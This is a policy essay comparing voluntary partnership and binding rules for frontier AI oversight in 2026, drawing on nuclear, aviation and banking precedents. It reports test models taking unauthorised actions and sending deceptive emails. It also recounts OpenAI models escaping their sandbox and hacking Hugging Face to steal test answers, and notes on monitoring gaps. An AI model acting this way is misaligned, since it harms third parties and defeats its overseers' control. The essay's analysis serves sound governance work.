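The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has had an unstable history. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has since replaced "AI" in the name with "Super Intelligence". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the centre has no permanent legal standing, and one director lost the job after four days because White House officials worried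 about his ties to Anthropic. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

Testing expanded in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached agreements with the centre in 2024. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to NIST, developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. This lets testers find out what a model could do for a criminal who got past its safeguards.

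Testing AI models without safeguards can put people outside the test at risk. For cybersecurity tests in July, Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It found that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. A person harmed in such a test might not know whether to sue the developer or the government, so a testing agreement should specify which of them pays.

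On 4 August the White House briefed a group of leading AI companies on the voluntary scheme that Trump had ordered in June. Under the scheme, a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The White House had not published the scheme by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined these terms. The scheme apparently leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

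Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether a developer has kept its side of the agreement. Smaller developers, which may have no way to get the government's approval, also fear that customers will prefer models that have it.

A test just before release comes too late to prevent some accidents. OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents involved in testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another and sharing ways to attack other systems.

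### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government intervened in one release before the August scheme existed. According to The Information, Altman told employees on 24 June that OpenAI would first offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The government approved the 20 partners one by one, according to Quartz (2026).

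OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms the request. It says that such a process keeps the company's best tools from users and should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began. Altman says in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that the company made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration.

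No law required OpenAI to agree, and the June order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of models. But Anthropic had recently withdrawn access to two of its models because of a Commerce Department directive, so OpenAI had reason to think a refusal could lead to an order. It also believed that cooperating was the quickest way to a full release. Under those conditions, OpenAI accepted a two-week delay. The episode is weaker evidence that the review made the model safer, since Altman's quoted remarks don't specify what the company changed.

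### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Cooperation on security flaws is easier, because nearly everyone benefits from a repair. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Trump's June order called for, opened within the Treasury in July, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies and makers of open-source software report flaws, many of them found by AI models. Officials confirm the flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the repairs.

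Suppose an AI model finds 10,000 flaws in a widely used program whose maintainers can repair 50 a week. Repairing all of them would take almost four years. If the clearinghouse can identify the 100 most dangerous, the maintainers can repair those in two weeks.

The White House (2026) announced at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no figures for repairs. Companies may still hesitate to tell officials about their own weaknesses, because the officials might pass the information to a regulator. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says success depends on the industry's trust. Companies can also use other sharing schemes, and *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes some that states and private groups have started.

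### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

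1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
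4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The agreement creates no legal requirements for now, but its text says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the agreement as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

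The text leaves each company to decide how strict its controls should be. The auditor must assess whether those controls are "operating as intended", which is easier than assessing whether they are good enough. Suppose a developer decides to check 1 per cent of its agents' actions for signs of hacking, and does so. An auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended, even though it would miss most attacks.

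Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside auditors and deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. If the standards apply to all six companies and specify what the controls must achieve, they will fix much of this problem.

A broken promise might also have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its audits. After an accident, a victim's lawyer could cite the Joint Commitment as evidence of what a careful developer does. But none of this would happen until someone discovered the breach.

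### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looks for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

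The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that doesn't match the company scores it reports.) The best results were for labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks.

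These scores measure what companies disclosed. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. A high score also does not prove that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but this information also helps advertise the models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent, but the members include the leading developers, which have more money and attract more scrutiny.

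The design of the commitments was a clearer failure. The wording was vague, and the White House created no way to monitor the companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared private information with the government, and both shared it under signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute. A specific agreement with a named agency may therefore work better than a general promise, though two companies are too few to be sure. The 2026 accord adds an outside auditor, but its four layers do not include the public reporting that Wang and colleagues recommend.

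### Why the nuclear operators' institute lasted

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident, has lasted more than 45 years. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant and then rates it. The institute doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the companies' chief executives at a yearly meeting. The head of a badly run company has to face other chief executives who know its ratings and whose own plants could suffer from its mistakes.

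Embarrassment was not always enough to make a utility improve. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then blamed the owner's senior management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute, Joseph Rees concludes that its influence depended on having the NRC's power behind it. A utility that ignored the institute's private warnings risked having the NRC shut its plant.

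The courts have also limited how far the NRC can rely on the institute. The NRC at first left standards for training plant workers largely to the industry. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding standards, and the NRC issued a training rule in 1993.

AI developers share one of the nuclear utilities' motives for cooperating, since a disaster at one company could turn the public against them all. But no American agency has clear authority to shut down a developer for poor safety, the way the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. An institute run by developers could embarrass a careless member, but a member that ignored the institute would have less to fear than a utility would.

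### How delegation failed at Boeing

Supervised self-regulation can fail even when the regulator is powerful. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of aircraft on its behalf, because it can't hire enough engineers to check everything itself. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

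The 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing let the software move the aircraft's tail surface about four times as far. The FAA officials who allowed Boeing to leave the software out of the pilots' manual did not know about this change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

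A House committee that investigated the crashes identified a conflict of interest in the delegation. The employees who acted for the FAA still depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Delegation is only part of the explanation. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and they could have done that even if government engineers had certified the whole aircraft. American air travel also became very safe during decades of delegation. The bigger failure was in supervision, because the FAA had too few experts following the design closely enough to notice what Boeing had left out. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on the agency's behalf, and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

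The internal teams in the Joint Commitment will have a similar conflict of interest. Their members will work for the developer whose product launch they may need to delay, and no government agency will protect them if they do.

### Dean Ball's licensed private regulators

Ball's proposal would keep the expertise of private inspectors but make them independent of the companies they inspect:

1. A legislature creates a government commission. The commission licenses several private regulators that have the necessary skills and are independent of the industry.
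2. Each regulator publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer can choose a regulator, which certifies it if it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
4. People harmed when a customer misuses a certified developer's model can't sue the developer for damages, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The regulator can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can revoke the regulator's licence.

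Ball justifies the legal protection by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he argues that no developer could pay for all the harm people do with the help of AI. But unlike a phone line, a model might teach its user how to commit fraud, and its developer can often detect the attempt. Ball would keep developers liable for what their own systems do without a customer's involvement, so the protection would not cover OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during a test.

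Competing regulators might attract developers by being lenient. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes a regulator's licence, every developer that regulator certified loses its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer then has a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. This threat would be hard to carry out in a small industry. If four of the five leading developers used the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once. The commission might hesitate to do that, just as governments hesitate to let a large bank fail.

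The protection also does the opposite of a liability backstop. Suppose criminals use a certified developer's model to steal $2 billion from bank customers, and the police recover only $100 million. Under ordinary law, the victims could sue the developer for the other $1.9 billion and try to prove that it had been careless. Under Ball's main proposal, they would have to prove at least gross negligence, and if they couldn't, neither the developer nor the government would owe them anything.

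Ball suggests some weaker versions, including one that protects developers only when property damage is below a limit such as $500 million. With that limit, the victims in this example could sue as before, and developers would still have a financial reason to prevent the largest disasters.

A legislature could instead combine full protection with a compensation fund that certified developers pay for, similar to the one for vaccine injuries. Ball cites estimates that about 85 per cent of the money in the vaccine programme reaches victims, compared with about half in ordinary injury lawsuits.

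## Binding constraint, and how it compares with partnership

A top-down constraint is a binding rule that the state sets and enforces, such as a licence, a requirement for approval before release, a stop order or a ban. It applies whether or not the developer agrees, whereas Dean Ball's private regulators would have no authority over a developer that chose not to join.

### The case for binding rules

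Money can't repair every harm. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic that killed 10 million people, a liability backstop could do no more than compensate their families. The state can protect people from such a disaster only by preventing it, which is why a nuclear reactor needs a licence as well as insurance.

Competition also makes voluntary promises hard to keep. Suppose five developers each want to test their new models for three more months. If all five wait, none loses customers to the others. But a developer that waits alone loses $3 billion in sales, so each releases its model early. A rule that requires all five to wait would let each finish testing without losing those sales.

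The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

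Developers sometimes keep their promises despite competition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A national law also relieves competitive pressure only among the companies it covers. If American developers had to wait three months and Chinese developers did not, the Americans would still fear losing customers. President Trump has opposed strict rules partly for this reason.

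### What the laws and bills would do

| Text | Main requirement | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep models secure | The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a safety plan, follow it and submit to outside checks | Temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent | July bill in a House committee, with a revised version announced |
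| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | The government can withhold approval | In the Senate since 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators | The commerce secretary can block a release | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic checks by outside evaluators | The government must show a court that a catastrophe is imminent | Private draft |
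| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Do not build superintelligent AI | Permanent ban | Before Congress since September |

#### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached the threshold for systemic risk. It must test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can demand documents and run its own tests on the model. It can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in revenue, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

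The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Independent experts consulted developers and others, then wrote a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means. Europe therefore used a partnership to work out the details of a binding law.

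#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Under the July version, as Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, a developer's duties grow with its size:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on its abilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
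- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed private verifier, which can inspect its records at any time.

A verifier that thinks a catastrophe is imminent must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary judgement, or for 90 days after a formal finding. The secretary can renew the 90-day order only with a new finding. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

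The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the verifier to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model could pass. At 2 per cent it would fail, but nobody can yet measure the risk that precisely. The benefits might also go mostly to the developer and its customers, while others bear the risk.

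The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that protect people better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. FRONTIER is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

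Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff called for a law to put independent monitors in every company instead of relying on volunteers.

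The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave the testing to private verifiers. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would let the government stop a developer from fully automating AI research by limiting how fast the developer's models gain abilities. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs says, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception". Jacobs, a Democrat, is sponsoring the bill with another Democrat and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

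Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than 20-fold in those 18 months. Rules written for today's agents could therefore be out of date before they take effect.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill's definition of a catastrophe is close to FRONTIER's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack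 or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove the danger in court. This requirement matters most when officials are unsure. Suppose they see a 20 per cent chance that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under a licensing system, they could refuse approval until the developer did more tests. Under Anthropic's draft, they would probably lose in court, because a 20 per cent chance does not prove that a disaster is imminent.

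*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In June, a Commerce Department directive was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But a court hearing also protects a developer from an administration that wants to punish it, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk.

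Amodei has since proposed more. On 30 November he outlined a law that would let the government block unsafe models and would put evaluators inside companies. It might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

#### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligent AI as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government.

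A ban is the simplest answer to a harm that no payment can repair, because nobody has to estimate the risk of each model. But it is hard to define which models to ban. Today's models already match people at many kinds of mental work and fail at others, so a court could read "match" as covering products that more than a billion people use, or as covering almost nothing. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but developers could get around it by training models more efficiently.

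#### Prospects in Congress and the states

Democrats take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, so they would have to win over dozens of Republicans. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AP expects an uphill battle.

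Some states already have binding rules. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. A report for California's governor recommended in November that the state set safety standards and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks California can act sooner than Congress because its governor and legislature largely agree.

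### How the two approaches compare

#### Information

Developers share more when they don't expect punishment, but a government can offer that protection within a strict system. American pilots, who must be licensed to fly, have been able to report safety mistakes to a programme run by NASA since 1976. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The programme has collected more than two million reports. This is good evidence that people will report mistakes under binding rules, but weaker evidence that AI developers would, because a pilot's report rarely delays a product worth billions of dollars.

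#### Speed

Partnership is faster to start than binding regulation. Trump's order of June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme, while the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models more than five years after it proposed the Act in April 2021. In an emergency, though, a government that already has legal powers can act faster than one that must negotiate. Having those powers can also speed up negotiation, as when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 soon after the government had used its powers against Anthropic.

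#### Enforceability

Developers met only about half of the checkable items in their 2023 promises to the White House, and nobody could penalise them for the rest. A binding rule has more force, but how much depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. FRONTIER's ordinary fine is up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. That is less than 1 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion, and less than the $3 billion that waiting would have cost in the earlier example. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day and could bring criminal charges.

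A regulator also needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release can bind only as far as the testing agency can keep up. A licensing office that fell behind would have to delay safe models or approve models without a proper check.

#### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The risk is more obvious under partnership, because developers help write the standards, but developers also lobby over binding rules, as Anthropic's draft shows. Most of the evidence on capture comes from other industries.

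An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is especially relevant to outside AI auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, studied factories that normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

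The July FRONTIER bill bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but lets a developer choose its auditor. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their evaluators as long as payment doesn't depend on the results. The Gujarat auditors' fees didn't depend on the results either, but an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers. A government could fix this cheaply under either approach by assigning auditors itself.

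#### Survival

A new president can end a policy that rests on a predecessor's order. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. A law lasts longer because the legislature has to repeal it, but a hostile administration can still cut the regulator's staff or decline to enforce it. Lawmakers can also weaken a law, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The nuclear operators' institute has outlasted eight presidents, so a partnership can be durable when its members fund it and a regulator backs it.

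### The Hugging Face break-in under each approach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a real computer system while the company was testing how well they could attack such systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had weakened their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models had no direct internet access, but they got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software around them. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers, broke into its systems and took the answers.

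Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the attack lasted about four and a half days. Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped it. OpenAI had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the damage when the two companies made contact. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

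#### Before the test

Partnership required very little of OpenAI at this stage. Its agreement with the government's testing centre covered the government's own evaluations, not how OpenAI contained its models in the laboratory. The Joint Commitment of September promises controls to stop models from hacking other systems, but each company decides how strict its controls are.

Binding rules would have helped only if they covered internal tests. A requirement for approval before release would not have covered a prototype that was never going on sale. The EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, might not have applied. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only of systems that a company offers to others.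 Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing.

FRONTIER would have done somewhat better, because its safety plans must cover internal use and its verifiers could have inspected the test environment. SAFE AI would have put government evaluators on site. Either could have led to a simple rule requiring developers to keep monitoring on during dangerous tests. In its later technical report, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company could have agreed to such a rule voluntarily, but the government could have punished it for forgetting to follow the rule only if the rule were binding.

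#### During the attack

Neither approach would have helped much during those four and a half days. Officials can't stop an attack they don't know about, and nobody has suggested that this one threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property, FRONTIER's threshold for an emergency order. An automatic cut-off in OpenAI's own systems would have worked faster than any order. The government's role is to make sure beforehand that the cut-off exists and works.

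#### After the attack

Here the voluntary response was fairly good. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face announced the break-in. It reported the flaw to the software's maker, tightened its security and asked outside researchers to review the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But OpenAI chose its own reviewers and decided what to publish, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on the company to reveal more. A less well-known victim might never have found out whose models attacked it.

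Binding rules could have guaranteed a report to the government. State laws count some incidents only if they cause actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so they may not have required a report here. The July FRONTIER bill counts any loss of control over a model, and Europe's code of practice calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. SAFE AI's liability rule could have made it easier for Hugging Face to claim its costs. That claim would not have needed a government backstop, because OpenAI could easily have paid.

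### Starting with cooperation and escalating

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and punish only those who don't cooperate. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the base, where officials and companies talk. If a company refuses to fix a problem, the regulator moves up through warnings, fines and criminal charges to suspending or revoking its licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

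For an AI developer that ran dangerous tests without monitoring, the steps might be:

1. Officials point out the problem and agree a date for fixing it.
2. If the developer misses the date, they issue a formal warning and send in an auditor at its expense.
3. They fine it for each day the problem continues.
4. They forbid it to run such tests.
5. They suspend its right to train or use new models.

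Companies are more likely to cooperate with a regulator's attempts at persuasion when it can also impose severe sanctions. The history of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant fits this idea, since years of private criticism did little until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down. Ayres and Braithwaite would also give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, so that the groups could object if the regulator became too friendly with the industry.

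The FRONTIER Act has too few enforcement options between fines and emergency orders. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make a developer fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent. Without them, officials could have to choose between a fine that a rich developer can ignore and an emergency order that they can't yet justify.

Escalation is risky with AI developers because it assumes that the first failure will be small enough to learn from. Braithwaite studied coal mines and nursing homes, where inspectors see many minor violations, but an AI developer's first serious failure could be a catastrophe. For the most dangerous activities, such as testing whether a model can design a pathogen, the state should start with a binding rule.

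The top penalty also has to be believable. If thousands of hospitals depend on a developer, officials may hesitate to shut it down, just as they would hesitate to let it fail. They could solve much of this problem by suspending its new models and leaving the existing ones running. That would hurt the developer's owners without cutting off its customers.

### The banking bargain

In exchange for government support, American banks accept far more control than AI developers do. The government insures each depositor for up to $250,000 at each bank, and the Federal Reserve lends to sound banks that run short of cash. Banks must pay premiums that rise with their risk, admit examiners and fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital. If a bank's capital falls too low, regulators can close it. Few banks could do without this arrangement, because most depositors would leave an uninsured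 bank.

The savings-and-loan crisis showed what happens when the government gives protection and neglects the conditions. In 1980 Congress raised the insurance limit for savings institutions from $40,000 to $100,000. Regulators then lowered capital requirements and let hundreds of insolvent institutions stay open. Their owners had nothing left to lose and could still attract insured deposits, so many gambled on property loans. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

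In 1991 Congress told bank regulators to act earlier. As a bank's capital falls, they must stop it from paying dividends and then limit its growth. If its capital drops to 2 per cent of its assets, they normally have to close it within 90 days. Fixed triggers make it harder for officials to put off a painful decision, but they work only if they are based on the right measure. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, yet it looked well capitalised because the official measure left out large losses on its bonds.

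#### What a developer might accept in exchange

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed charters for AI companies modelled on the licensing of national banks. A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and executives would certify its safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework is not yet a bill. A government could also offer support to developers that accept such duties, as governments do for banks.

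Suppose a government promise to cover accident damages between $10 billion and $50 billion would be worth $500 million a year to a developer by lowering its financing costs. The government offers this liability backstop only if the developer admits inspectors, secures its model weights and lets officials suspend a dangerous model. If meeting these conditions costs the developer $300 million a year, it gains $200 million a year by accepting.

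If the government makes the same promise without conditions, the developer keeps the full $500 million and has no reason to accept any. The government can ask for conditions later, but it then has to threaten to withdraw protection that investors already rely on.

An implicit guarantee weakens the government's bargaining position even if no accident ever happens. Suppose the government has promised nothing, but investors already see an 80 per cent chance that it would pay after a disaster. A formal promise would add only about $100 million a year to what the developer already has for free, so the developer would turn down conditions that cost $300 million.

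The kind of support also affects who benefits. A loan guarantee could give the government just as much leverage, but it would protect lenders and encourage the developer to borrow more. If the government instead guaranteed compensation for accident victims, or promised to keep essential services running through a bankruptcy, it would secure the same conditions and its money would help people outside the company.

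The bargain is weaker for AI than for banking, partly because regulators have no measure of a model's danger equivalent to a bank's capital ratio. They would have to use cruder triggers, such as a failed containment test, an unreported incident or too little cash to keep serving hospitals for six months. The richest developers also need the support less than banks do. Anthropic has enough cash to refuse it, and a reckless developer that expects to win the AI race may refuse it too. For harms that nobody can pay for, the state therefore needs rules that bind developers whether or not they want a backstop.

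Developers would want support much more after a crash in AI shares or a serious accident, but the government would then be under pressure to help within days. When the government rescued AIG, it took a majority stake in the company but still let AIG's trading partners collect in full. To get safety conditions from an AI developer, the government would have to set them before a crisis, while it could still refuse support.
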